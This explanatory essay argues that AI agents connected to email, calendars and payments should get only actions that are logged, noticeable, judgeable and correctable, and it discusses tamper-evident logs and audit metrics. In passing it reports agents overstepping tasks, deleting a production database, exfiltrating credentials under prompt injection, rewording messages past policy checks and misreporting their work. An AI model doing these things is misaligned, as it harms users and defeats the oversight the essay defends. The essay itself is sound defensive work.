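# Auditability as a condition for giving AI agents access to tools and accounts

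## What does it mean for an AI agent's actions to be auditable?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, not only by producing text. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives examples ranging from sorting incoming service requests to researching a topic across several sources and drafting an email to a team about the findings. Many organisations now connect agents to their email, files, calendars, chat and payments, and must decide which actions to allow. One rule is to allow only actions that a person could notice and check afterwards.

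*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability from auditing and accountability. Auditing is reconstructing what an agent did from trustworthy evidence. Accountability is the ability to determine whether the agent followed policy and who is responsible if it did not. Auditability is the property of the system that makes both possible, and it must be built in before anything goes wrong.

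### From an instruction to a change in the calendar

A hypothetical charity that runs a food bank has five paid staff and a volunteer treasurer who reviews the accounts once a month. The office manager uses an AI assistant connected to the charity's email, calendar, shared drive, team chat and accounting software. One morning she asks it to move Thursday's volunteer meeting to three o'clock and draft a note to Mike about the change.

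The language model inside the assistant can't access the calendar directly. It works through tools, which are single operations that an agent can call, such as searching a mailbox or creating a file. A connector links the agent to a set of tools in one outside service. Many connectors follow a shared technical standard, the Model Context Protocol, and *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the sequence of messages. The application that the office manager is typing into requests a list of tools from the server behind each connector and receives their names, descriptions and expected inputs. The model reads the list alongside her instruction and picks a tool. It probably starts with a search to identify which calendar entry is "Thursday's volunteer meeting". The application sends that call to the server, which returns a result. The model uses the result to choose the next call, which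 changes the meeting time, and then starts on the note for Mike.

Her one sentence led to at least three calls, and the model chose each of them. The protocol's term for this arrangement is "model-controlled". Every call passes through both the application and the outside service, so either could keep a record of it.

The credential behind the call also affects what the server will do. When the office manager first linked her mailbox, she agreed to one or more scopes. A scope is the set of operations that a credential permits in a service. Google offers developers one Gmail scope for viewing messages and settings, another for sending email, and another described as "Manage drafts and send emails", but none for drafts alone. An organisation that wants its assistant to write drafts but never send them therefore has to set that limit somewhere else, for instance in the connector's list of tools.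 Anthropic's *Gmail* page, which describes the connector for the company's assistant Claude, has separate entries for creating a draft, sending a message, replying and forwarding, so an administrator can switch these on or off individually.

Without such limits, an agent tends to have the same access as its user. Stanford University IT's *Responsible Agentic AI* warns staff that an agent may be able to get into any folder, mailing list or research system that their own account can open. That access can also grow. In August 2026 Android Authority reported that Claude, which could previously read and summarise Gmail messages, could now send them. An organisation that had already approved "email" might find that its approval now covered more than before. Some tools carry labels that mark them as read-only or destructive, but Model Context Protocol (2026) treats these labels as hints, which applications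 must not rely on unless they trust the server that supplied them. For these reasons the rule applies to single actions such as "creating a draft" or "sending a message", whose auditability can be usefully judged, rather than to "email" as a whole.

### Three tests, and what the check is worth

In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes a working practice close to the rule. His team asks four things about a proposed agent: what content it will read that an outsider could have tampered with, what it can do and under whose identity, how bad the worst outcome would be, and whether security staff can see its actions and tell them apart from a person's. One agent that went through this review helps engineers during security incidents. It can read production logs, post in Slack and write new documents, but it cannot edit or delete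 anything. All its actions appear in the system the security team already monitors, so anything unexpected would surface in "minutes, not weeks". Visibility is one of four considerations in that review, whereas the rule makes it a condition of access. That condition has three tests.

An agent's actions must first be recorded, because nobody can check an action that left no trace. Ordinary software can fail to do this. Until May 2024, according to Google's *Introducing audit logs for these API-based actions* (2024), administrators could not see in the Google Drive log when a program had downloaded files through Google's APIs. An AI assistant that downloaded donor records this way would have left no entry there for administrators to see.

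A record is of little use, though, if nobody has a reason to open it. The test of noticing covers how an unexpected action would come to a responsible person's attention and how long that would take, which is the detection delay. If the assistant moves the wrong meeting, a volunteer will probably ask about it the same day. If it pays the wrong invoice, nobody may notice until the treasurer's next visit. This test is stricter than the definition used by Nian and colleagues, who measure detection delay but allow a system to meet their definition even if it is slow to reveal a violation. Their definition makes sense for an auditor who already has a reason to investigate, but it is too lenient for a charity with no auditor, where a mistake that nobody happens to notice will go uncorrected.

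The person who notices an action must then be able to judge whether it was proper. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries a database and a log that records the call but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor cannot make that judgment. In their formal treatment, checking a record against a policy can show that the agent complied, show that it violated the policy, or leave the question undecided. One missing field can make a whole class of policies impossible to check, however many events the log contains.

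Even a full record may not be enough for someone who does not know what the agent was supposed to be doing. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices, discovers that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the work can go on. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, so a bookkeeper who saw only the payment line would find nothing wrong. But renewing a contract was never part of the task, and it commits the organisation legally.

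The value of passing these tests also depends on whether anyone can still correct the action. OpenAI asks security teams which outcomes are irreversible and which would be hard to detect afterwards, and it lists sending funds and transmitting protected information among the effects that are difficult to undo. The harm from late detection depends partly on whether the action can be reversed. The office manager can move the volunteer meeting back to its old time at any point before that time arrives, so noticing the change a day late does little harm. If the agent has paid a fraudster, a day's delay may already be too long. After a late check, the charity can still warn the people affected and revoke the agent's access, but it can't repair the original mistake.

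### Five actions at the charity

The answers below assume the charity as described, with an assistant that works through the office manager's own account.

| Action | Does it leave a record? | Will someone notice? | Can that person judge it? | Can anyone still correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Possibly, in the drive's administrator log | Unlikely; the file looks the same afterwards | Only by knowing which task called for it | Not once the contents have gone further |
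| Drafting an email | Yes, in the drafts folder | Yes, when the office manager comes to send it | Yes, from the text and the address | Yes, by editing or deleting the draft |
| Sending an email | Yes, in the sent folder | Perhaps, if a recipient replies or complains | Usually, from the text and the address | No; a second email can only explain or apologise |
| Moving a meeting | Yes, in the calendar | Yes, probably within a day | Yes; anyone who planned to attend can | Yes, until the original time arrives |
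| Paying an invoice | Yes, in the accounts and on the bank statement | Yes, but perhaps a month later | Yes, with the invoice and the original order to hand | Sometimes, if the bank or the payee cooperates |

Moving a meeting and drafting both do well in every column. Paying an invoice leaves the best record of the five but still does badly, because the treasurer visits once a month and money is hard to get back. If she looked at new payments every morning, it would do better with the same software and permissions. Auditability depends on people's habits as well as on what a service stores, so two organisations could reasonably give different answers for the same connector.

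Reading a file feels cautious because it changes nothing, but for the same reason nobody is likely to notice it. The record is also harder to use than it looks. Google's *Drive log events* lists the actor as the email address of the user who performed the action. An assistant working through the office manager's account would presumably appear under her address, so a trustee checking the log could not tell from that entry which files she had opened and which the assistant had. This is the difficulty behind Clinton's question about telling an agent's actions from a user's.

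### Least privilege, explanation and approval

Auditability is easy to confuse with least privilege, an existing security rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs. Díaz and colleagues want an agent's permissions to change with its current task, so that an assistant doing creative writing could not delete files. They list limited powers and observable actions as separate principles, and they are right to do so. Suppose the charity's assistant writes a monthly summary of the families the food bank has helped, and can view only one folder of case notes. Its access is about as narrow as it could be, yet if it opened one family's notes while answering an unrelated question, probably nobody would ever find out. Now suppose it can edit all the staff calendars when it needs only one. That breaks least privilege, but people would spot a stray change to their own week fairly quickly.

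A written explanation of an agent's reasoning can help a person judge an action, but it cannot replace a record of the action. Díaz and colleagues, who would have agents expose their planning where feasible, give the example of a user who tells an agent to "email Mike about the project update". The agent picks the wrong Mike and shares sensitive information with him. It may have had a sensible-looking reason, such as a recent exchange with that Mike, but the office manager can see the error from the address on the message without knowing the reason. An assistant can also give a clear and plausible account of how it reached an answer when no log shows which files it opened.

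Approval is permission that a person gives before an action takes effect. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude by default asks before it sends an email or shares a file. In Auto mode, Claude can take such actions without asking, unless the organisation requires approval or an automated check flags them as risky. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some risky actions.

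A person can approve one action without knowing about an earlier one that led to it. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts a reply. A reviewer can block the reply, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records. At the charity, the office manager might approve a good email to a donor without knowing that the assistant had read a dozen families' case notes to write it. In Auto mode, the assistant might move Thursday's meeting without asking anyone, and two volunteers might then write in to ask why.

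## Why should access depend on whether someone could check afterwards?

When two volunteers write in about Thursday's meeting, they are doing a check that nobody planned. If the office manager had reviewed every calendar change before approving it, she might have caught the mistake sooner, but she would also have had to read all the correct ones.

Nobody can fully predict what an agent will do with its tools. A person could approve each action beforehand, but people who approve many actions stop reading them properly. For the agent to save work, some of its actions have to run without approval, and some of those will be wrong. An organisation should therefore allow unapproved actions only where a responsible person will learn of errors in time to limit the harm.

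### Why prediction and approval fall short

Clinton describes an incident-response agent that his team moved from one Claude model to a newer one in November 2025 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. The agent then found the cause of a fault before the human responder arrived, and messaged a second agent, which could write code, to ask for a fix. Its builders had not foreseen this, and a list of its permissions would not have helped anyone predict it, because the agent stayed within them the whole time. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and the team later worked out from the logs what had happened.

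Better models won't necessarily solve this problem. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Outsiders can also steer an agent through prompt injection, by placing instructions in content it reads. If an agent reads a food bank's email, anyone can try this repeatedly. On one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times.

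Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness. A later Anthropic test provides stronger evidence. According to the software vendor Hyrax, testers who were clicking through permission requests stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But users in ordinary work reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, so people do seem to read carefully when decisions are large and infrequent. This is a reason to reserve approvals for a few actions that matter.

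An automated reviewer stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, far more than the human testers did, but someone still has to find the other 116 later.

Another answer is containment, which means putting hard limits on what the agent can reach. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort there. Containment caps the damage, but an assistant that can't reach the calendar can't move a meeting, so the organisation still has to decide which actions to allow within the limits. It makes sense to ask then whether anyone would notice an error, partly because people can't learn from an error they don't notice. The office manager won't withdraw a permission if she has no reason to think it is causing problems.

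### Recording a break-in instead of preventing it

Computer security researchers had a version of this idea fifty years ago. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) is best known for its eight design principles, but it also describes two more that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. One was "compromise recording", the idea that a mechanism that reliably records a breach can sometimes replace a more elaborate one that prevents it. Their example was an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in easily, but only by damaging the cabinet, and the next person to use it will see the damage. For computers, they suggested showing each file's owner the date and time of its last use, provided nobody could tamper with that record.

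They also explained why designers rarely relied on this. A computer break-in usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage, including the record of the tampering. Agents add a difficulty that the padlock example doesn't cover. Anthropic warns that after a poisoned document has steered an agent into sending data out, the log may show only a successful, authorised call. Nobody has tampered with the record, but it looks like ordinary work.

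Another of their examples was a stolen battle plan. If the commander knows the enemy has it, he can draw up a new plan, making the stolen copy worthless. Detection works there because the secret is replaceable. The charity can also change a stolen password, but it can't replace a family's history if someone steals the case notes.

Two of the eight main principles also bear on the rule. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege partly because it reduces the number of programs to audit after a misuse. They also wanted systems to refuse access by default, because if a system wrongly refuses access, someone will soon complain, but if it wrongly allows access, everything appears to work and the mistake may go unseen. The charity's office manager, for example, would report within the hour that her assistant couldn't open the volunteer rota, but nobody would report that it could open the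 case notes.

### Access first, review later

Povey (1999) turned the idea into a full system of access control in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*. The paper begins with an employee who comes in early to print a proposal before a deadline. Someone has changed the printer's settings, the system administrator can't be found, and the employee isn't allowed to edit the settings file. An ordinary system would refuse the edit, and the employee would miss the deadline. Povey argued that security designers overlook the risk of withholding access when they weigh the risk of granting it.

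He sorted actions into legitimate ones that the system already allows, dangerous ones that it must always block, and questionable ones in between. His approach, which he called optimistic security, was to let the questionable ones through, record them, and have an administrator review them later and reverse any that were improper. He built a prototype that saved a copy of each file before a user changed it, so the administrator could restore the old version.

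Povey's approach assumes that users generally behave well, that they need questionable actions only now and then, and that an administrator can recover from the damage. His formal rules require every permitted operation to have a matching operation that returns the data to a valid state, and the system must refuse to run any operation without one. The system must also verify who each user is and record every action, with its reversal, in a log that users can add to but not alter. Only an administrator may grant access. He thought the approach was wrong for accounting and finance, where the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience, and better suited to collaborative, urgent work such as health care.

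In a thesis on audit-based access control, Dekker describes a system that lets doctors keep working when a patient's consent is missing and deal with the paperwork later. The designers of the Dutch national system for exchanging health records made a similar choice.

### Do agents meet Povey's conditions?

The condition that users behave well is the hardest to transfer to AI agents. Povey could rely on an employee who knew that an administrator would read the log and might punish misuse. *Evaluating Usage Control Deterrents* (Padayachee and Eloff, 2012) explains that such deterrence depends on how certain, severe and quick the punishment is, and concedes that optimistic access is open to exploitation without it. An agent has no job to lose. The office manager does, and she may supervise the assistant more carefully if she will have to answer for what it does, but that doesn't deter a stranger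 who hides instructions in an email.

Part of their design does apply to agents. Each user starts with a high level of trust, and the system lowers it after unjustified use, so the user sees less and less. An organisation can likewise remove a tool from an agent after a bad week. It should be slower to assume that a good record will last, because Clinton's agent changed its behaviour when only the model had changed.

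Povey accepted that recovery might take a lot of work because he expected it to be rare. That expectation fits agents badly. Povey's employee needed the printer file once, whereas an assistant may move meetings and rename files all day, so even a low error rate produces regular errors. If it took 200 actions a day and got 1% of them wrong, someone would have to find and fix two mistakes every day.

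Whether anyone can recover depends on the action. Povey left network communications, which would include sending an email, as an open problem because it was unclear what would count as undoing them. He also saw that a reversal can be incomplete. If a user loosens the permissions on an important file and the administrator later tightens them, the administrator still can't be sure what the user did in the meantime. At the charity, the assistant might share a folder through a public link for an afternoon. Removing the link is easy, but that wouldn't delete any copies people made while it was open.

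So agents in general do not meet Povey's conditions, although some of their actions do. Moving a meeting comes close, as long as the record shows that the assistant moved it. Paying an invoice is the kind of action he excluded from the start.

### What faster detection is worth

A simple model helps to separate the cases. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from any study. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, I the harm that nobody can undo, h the further harm for each day that the error stands, and d the detection delay in days. Then:

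Expected loss = p × (I + h × d)

Suppose the assistant updates delivery addresses for food parcels and gets 1% of them wrong. Each wrong address costs the charity $200 a day in wasted food and driving, and none of the harm is permanent. If someone checks the list once a month and finds the error after 30 days, the expected loss per update is 1% of $6,000, or $60. If someone checks every day, it is 1% of $200, or $2. If each error also lost $50,000 that nobody could get back, perhaps because the action was a payment to a fraudster, the expected loss would be $560 with monthly checks and $502 with daily ones.

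| Harm that nobody can undo | Loss if noticed after 30 days | Loss if noticed after 1 day | Loss if noticed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60 | $2 | $0 |
| $50,000 | $560 | $502 | $500 |

Going from monthly to daily checks saves $58 per action in both rows. That is nearly the whole loss for the addresses but about a tenth of the loss for the payment. The loss on the payment would be at least $500 however fast the audit was. To reduce it to $2 with daily checks, the charity would need an error rate of about one in 25,000 instead of one in 100.

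The formula treats each error as a one-off, but agents can repeat the same mistake, so it probably understates the value of a quick check. If the assistant misreads a form and adds one wrong address every day, and each costs the charity $200 a day until somebody notices, the charity will have lost $93,000 after 30 days. A single error would have cost $6,000 over the same time. When errors repeat like this, the loss grows roughly with the square of the delay.

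The formula also assumes that somebody will eventually notice. If the assistant reads a file it shouldn't have read, nobody may ever find out, and then d has no sensible value. The formula leaves out the benefit of the action too. An organisation might reasonably accept an expected loss of $60 on something that saves it $500 of work, though it would still do better to check daily and reduce the expected loss to $2.

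### Some acts are irreversible

The payment row in the table illustrates an objection to the rule. Even with a perfect record, an alert treasurer and an invoice to check the payment against, the charity would still lose the money. Someone concerned mainly about disasters might conclude that stopping bad actions matters much more than auditing them.

Nian and colleagues reply to this view that blocking and auditing can work together, since the actions that software allows still need a trace. Their example is Aegis, which examines each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and keeps a signed record in every case. In tests it stopped all 48 attacks, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The perfect score is only slightly reassuring, because some of the same researchers built Aegis and the test used just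 48 hand-picked attacks. The small delay is the more useful result, because it means that an organisation can have both kinds of control with little delay to its agents' work.

But that reply shows only that the two are compatible. The objection is correct for irreversible acts. Auditability is necessary for letting an action run unapproved, but it is not sufficient where the permanent harm is large. Povey's scheme had the same limit, since it blocked dangerous actions however good the log was. Clinton likewise wants a person to review any destructive or irreversible decision. For an assistant that handles email and also uses web searches, he recommends letting it write drafts but never send them outside the organisation by itself.

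This exception need not bring back the flood of approval requests. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible in Anthropic's study of how people use its agents. At that rate, 1,000 actions would produce eight requests, few enough for a person to read properly. The figure may not apply to office work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) reports that the agents in the same study worked mostly on software, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version. An assistant that mostly writes to donors would request approval far more often.

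### Staff may connect agents anyway

Other critics have the opposite worry, that if the charity refuses every connector that fails the tests, the office manager may link her mailbox to a personal AI account and tell no one. Clinton says that refusals lead to this, and that the organisation then gets no records and generally has no way to switch the agent off.

Older evidence for this comes from file sharing. Johnson, Bellovin and colleagues (2009), in *Laissez-faire File Sharing*, argue that when a company's official system stops people from sharing files, they find another way, and the company can no longer audit who has seen what. People email attachments, lend each other passwords and carry data on USB sticks. The paper cites interviews with 17 employees at HP Labs and Merrill Lynch, all of whom used USB sticks. It also notes that stolen laptops accounted for 116 of the 570 data breaches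 in one 2008 database, and that limits on where staff can open shared data often push them to keep it on laptops. This evidence doesn't concern AI agents, but people have the same motive to get around restrictions on them, and connecting an agent is probably easier than copying files to a USB stick.

A strict rule can therefore reduce the auditability it is meant to protect, which is a good reason not to apply it as a flat refusal. The charity could instead check more often, or allow only some of a connector's tools. Johnson and colleagues suggest letting people override a policy inside the official system, so that administrators at least learn of the override. They also observe that people hesitate to let others edit a document when they might not be able to detect, trace or undo a bad change. Systems that make all three possible make people more willing to share. If so, better auditing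 would let the charity grant access more often.

However, an audit log detailed enough to judge the assistant's work on case notes may contain the notes themselves, which gives the charity a second sensitive file to protect. Nian and colleagues recommend recording selectively, redacting and encrypting, but they admit they have not shown which of these methods keeps a record good enough for an audit. For a small organisation with sensitive data, this seems a more serious problem than a few milliseconds of delay.

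### Would better-aligned models make the rule unnecessary?

An aligned model reliably does what its developers and users intend. If models become aligned enough, checking them might seem as pointless as checking a calculator's sums.

Nian and colleagues answer that many failures start outside the model, for example when a tool behaves differently after an update, an outside service changes, a person approves the wrong thing, or several agents interact badly. They add, correctly, that even a perfectly aligned model would be unauditable in a system that kept poor records. The first argument is stronger, because the second won't persuade someone who thinks a perfectly aligned model needs no audit.

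Anthropic reports that in a February 2026 exercise, one of its researchers tricked a colleague by email into giving Claude Code what looked like routine setup instructions. The instructions included a step to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, Claude had little reason to suspect them, and more loyalty to the user would hardly have helped. Anthropic's engineers comment that a human contractor would have done the same.

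People also tend to give better models more to do. Anthropic now routinely allows Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. In the formula, p falls while I and h rise. If errors become ten times rarer but the organisation hands over work in which each error does ten times the harm, the expected loss stays the same.

The objection would still have force if errors became rare enough, but an organisation has to find out whether they have. A common statistical rule of thumb is that if someone checks n independent cases and finds no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. To show that the assistant makes fewer than one error in 25,000 actions, the charity would need to check about 75,000 actions and find no errors. At 100 actions a day, that would take about two years, and the vendor would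 probably have changed the model several times by then.

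## What must a log record to show what an agent did?

Checking an agent's actions requires a record with enough detail to judge each one. A log is a system's record of actions, ideally one that the agent can't alter. A trace is the ordered record of one agent's run, including its inputs, tool calls, results and any written reasoning. Either can be thousands of lines long and still lack details that a reviewer needs.

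### One entry from the charity's log

Suppose the two volunteers wrote in because Thursday's meeting had moved to 10 a.m., although the office manager had asked for 3 p.m. The charity is in New York, and she would hope to find this entry in the log.

| Field | Entry | What nobody could tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday 1 December 2026, 9:14:07 a.m. | Whether the meeting moved before or after the volunteers got their reminder |
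| Actor | Assistant, through the office manager's account | Whether she or the assistant moved it |
| Instruction | "Move Thursday's volunteer meeting to three o'clock and draft a note to Mike" | Whether anyone had asked for the move |
| Tool | Update calendar event | What kind of action the assistant took |
| Parameters | Volunteer meeting, 3 December; new start 15:00 UTC | Whether the assistant sent the wrong time or the calendar mishandled the right one |
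| Permission in force | May edit staff calendars without asking | Whether the assistant broke a rule or followed a loose one |
| Approval | None required | Whether a person saw the change beforehand |
| Result | Succeeded; start changed from 2 p.m. to 10 a.m. | Whether the change took effect, and which time to restore |

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) is five hours ahead of New York in December. The assistant apparently sent "15:00" without converting it, so the calendar moved the meeting to 10 a.m. The office manager can now correct the meeting and search for other entries with the same mistake, since any other meeting the assistant moved that week may also be off by five hours.

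The permission field has to show the setting at the time of the call, because the setting may have changed by the time an administrator looks it up on Friday. The approval field contains "None required" because a reader couldn't tell from a blank field whether the change needed no approval or the system had failed to record one. Nian and colleagues describe this ambiguity and suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each stage.

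Even a complete log entry may not be enough on its own. In another of their examples, an agent tries to send an email and a policy check blocks it. The agent rewrites the message, and a person approves the second version. If the log held only the final email, an auditor would see what looked like a routine message and couldn't tell whether the agent had fixed a real problem or reworded the email to get past the check.

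*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that records eight fields for every action. It records the call the model proposed separately from the command that ran, along with the observed effects, the result of any automatic policy check and the identity of any human approver. It also records what the agent had read, which versions of the agent and its tools were running, and which other agent, if any, had delegated the work.

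The record of what the agent read could reveal instructions that a stranger had hidden in an email. The versions would help explain a change like the one in Clinton's incident-response agent.

The prototype deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that its form varies between providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that contracts may forbid logging it. Yet Clinton's team learned a good deal from the agent's reasoning, in which it noted that it had finished its task, that the human had not arrived, and that it might try to fix the problem itself. The Slack message to the second agent would have shown what the agent did but perhaps not why. If a vendor supplies the reasoning, it is probably worth keeping as a clue to motive.

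### Why the agent's own summary isn't a log

If an assistant makes a mistake and an office manager asks it what it did instead of checking the log, it will probably give a clear answer. But that answer is new text from the same model that made the mistake, and it may not match the calls that ran. In a long session, the application may also have condensed the earlier conversation to save space, so the model might be answering from a summary.

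One of Bindschaedler and colleagues' motivating cases dates from July 2025, when J. Lemkin reported on X that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Investigators of such a case need to know which command ran, which automatic check examined it and whether a person approved it. They also need to know whether the data can be restored, and the agent's claim isn't enough to settle that. If the charity's assistant deleted the volunteer rota and said it was gone for good, the office manager should still look in the drive's trash folder.

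Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* includes a sample in which a user asks Claude to fix a failing test. Claude calls a tool to read the test file and then reports that it has updated the test, but the sample contains no call that changes a file. Anthropic presumably shortened the example to fit the page. In a real audit, the same mismatch would mean either that the record was missing a call or that the update never happened, and an auditor who read only Claude's summary would have no reason to suspect either.

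### A chain of three entries

A good entry is weak evidence if someone could have rewritten it. One common protection uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a different one. With a secure function, nobody has a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it:

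Hash stored in entry *n* = H(entry *n* − 1)

The office manager's request led to three calls. The four-character hashes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Action | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the calendar for "volunteer meeting" | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Change the start to 15:00 UTC | 7c1e | 41b9 |
| 3 | Draft a note to Mike | 41b9 | e30d |

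Suppose someone wants to hide the error and changes entry 2 to 20:00 UTC, which would have been correct. Entry 2 now has a new hash, perhaps 9f52, but entry 3 still stores 41b9. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. The forger could update entry 3 to match, but this would change entry 3's hash. If the treasurer had saved the original hash, e30d, somewhere else the evening before, she would notice the change. If nobody had saved it, nobody could detect the forgery from the hashes, because the forged chain would be consistent.

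The end of the chain has the same weakness. If someone deletes entry 3, the last one, entries 1 and 2 still match, and a reviewer can detect the deletion only with a previously saved copy of entry 3's hash.

With that saved copy, the chain proves that the entries and their order haven't changed since the treasurer saved the hash. It doesn't prove that the entries were true when the system wrote them, and it can't reveal an action that the system never recorded. If the assistant opened a donor's file by a route that bypassed the recorder, the entries before and after would still link up without a gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not guarantee completeness. As future work, they suggest running the software that handles tool calls in protected hardware, so that an outsider could verify that nobody had modified it. Comparing the assistant's log with the calendar's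 and the drive's own records would be more practical for the charity.

### How well the flight recorder worked

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their prototype by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. With a plain log, they detected none of the tampering. With a hash chain, they detected edits and deletions at every position except the final event. They detected changes there too by sealing events in batches of 100 and computing one combined hash for each batch.

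Neither method caught a fork, in which someone keeps two complete and consistent histories and shows them to different people. The prototype caught all ten forks once it also published each batch's hash on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. These perfect scores follow almost directly from how hashes work, so they are mainly evidence that the software works as intended.

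The overhead figures are more informative. The full system added a median of about 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes for each, compared with 272 for the plain log. At 200 actions a day, the charity's assistant would produce about 37 megabytes of logs a year. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

The charity doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a third party to trust. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite to be enough. A small organisation could get much of the benefit by automatically emailing the latest hash to the treasurer.

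She should receive it on a schedule, though, rather than after a set number of events. The researchers assumed one event per second, so a batch of 100 would fill in under two minutes. An assistant that takes 200 actions a day would need half a day to fill the same batch, and until then an intruder could alter the latest entries without contradicting any saved hash.

Separate fields also made the logs easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, a text search for the policy check on a harmful action returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, and an office manager with that many to read may well give up. A search on the structured field returned only the correct one. The researchers planted the failure and wrote the queries themselves, and they compared their system with a plain text log instead of a mature audit product, so the difference in practice is probably smaller.

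### Measuring what a log can prove

Nian and colleagues offer a way to score a whole system. They define five dimensions of auditability, each with its own measures.

Action recoverability measures how many relevant actions appear in the record and how many of the necessary fields are recorded for each. If the charity's log held 95 of 100 calendar changes but four of the eight fields for each, it would score 95% on the first measure and 50% on the second. Lifecycle coverage is the share of stages, such as retries and approvals, that the record includes. Policy checkability is the share of rules for which an auditor can tell from the record alone whether they were followed. Responsibility attribution is the share of actions an auditor can trace through the full chain from the user to the outside service. Evidence integrity has four levels: no protection, a log that only accepts additions,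 a hash chain, and digital signatures that an outsider can verify.

A system must reach a minimum on every dimension, so excellent signatures can't make up for missing parameters. This makes sense because an auditor who lacks one necessary fact can't get it from another part of the log. But Nian and colleagues don't say where to set the minimums. Their method also handles only rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. It could test "no payment without approval" but not "don't reveal anything that could identify a client", and the second rule probably matters more to a food bank.

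Their evidence that existing systems fall short is indirect. They ran a scanner on six open-source agent projects and got 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accepted unchecked input from the model. They argue that such systems are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a program can log every use of a dangerous tool, so the count is weak evidence of how many projects keep poor logs.

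They also examined what an auditor could recover without a log. Their method hides a statistical pattern in the words each agent writes, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. With groups of four to six agents, it attributed about 82–87% of the text fragments correctly. In a test that removed all identifying labels, its score for attributing text to agents was only 21.5–24.5%, although the comparison methods scored 4.2% at most. The method can't replace a log because even a perfect score would show only which agent wrote the text, and not whether an agent had, for example, paid an invoice.

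The paper's own researchers developed all three of its tools and have not yet fully audited a single deployed system. The most usable part for now is the Auditability Card, six questions for developers to answer about their products. Five match the dimensions, and the sixth is about what happens when logs are missing.

### Common names for log fields

Records from different companies are easier to compare when they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that software produces about its own operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for operations such as invoking an agent and executing a tool, with fields for the agent's name, version and model. The conversation history and system instructions are optional, so a trace could follow the conventions exactly and still omit the office manager's request.

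The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. Organisations should expect to revise any alerts they build around these field names.

### What Claude Cowork records

What an agent product logs can change quickly, as with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. On 17 July 2026, Clinton wrote that neither Anthropic's formal audit logs nor its Compliance API, which lets organisations retrieve records for legal and security reviews, captured Cowork activity. Customers instead had to collect a live stream of events in OpenTelemetry's format, which included each tool call and its parameters.

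Anthropic has since closed part of this gap. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces that Enterprise customers can now retrieve Cowork sessions through that API, as a beta feature. The announcement covers only the Compliance API, so it's unclear whether the formal audit logs now include Cowork. Anthropic still warns administrators that the event stream "doesn't replace audit logging for compliance purposes".

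The table applies the card's six questions to Cowork, based on Anthropic's documentation.

| Question | What Cowork's transcripts and event stream offer |
|---|---|
| Which actions do they record? | Tool calls and results, with long ones cut short unless the customer requests more |
| Which stages? | Whether a user approved or rejected a call, or existing permissions allowed it |
| Which rules can someone check? | Rules about approval, from the stream; rules about content, only where the record includes that content |
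| Who was responsible? | A named user; for scheduled cloud tasks, an agent and, when known, the person who started the run |
| What protects the record? | Anthropic holds the transcripts, and customers can't edit or delete them through the Compliance API |
| What if something is missing? | Placeholders mark many of the gaps but don't always give the cause |

The transcripts never include the model's reasoning, so the charity couldn't reconstruct an agent's motives from them as Clinton's team did. A PDF appears only as a placeholder. If the assistant misread a scanned invoice, the treasurer would have to find the original elsewhere. When a session runs on a user's own computer, the transcript omits any local file the session didn't send, because Anthropic records only what passes between that computer and Anthropic's servers.

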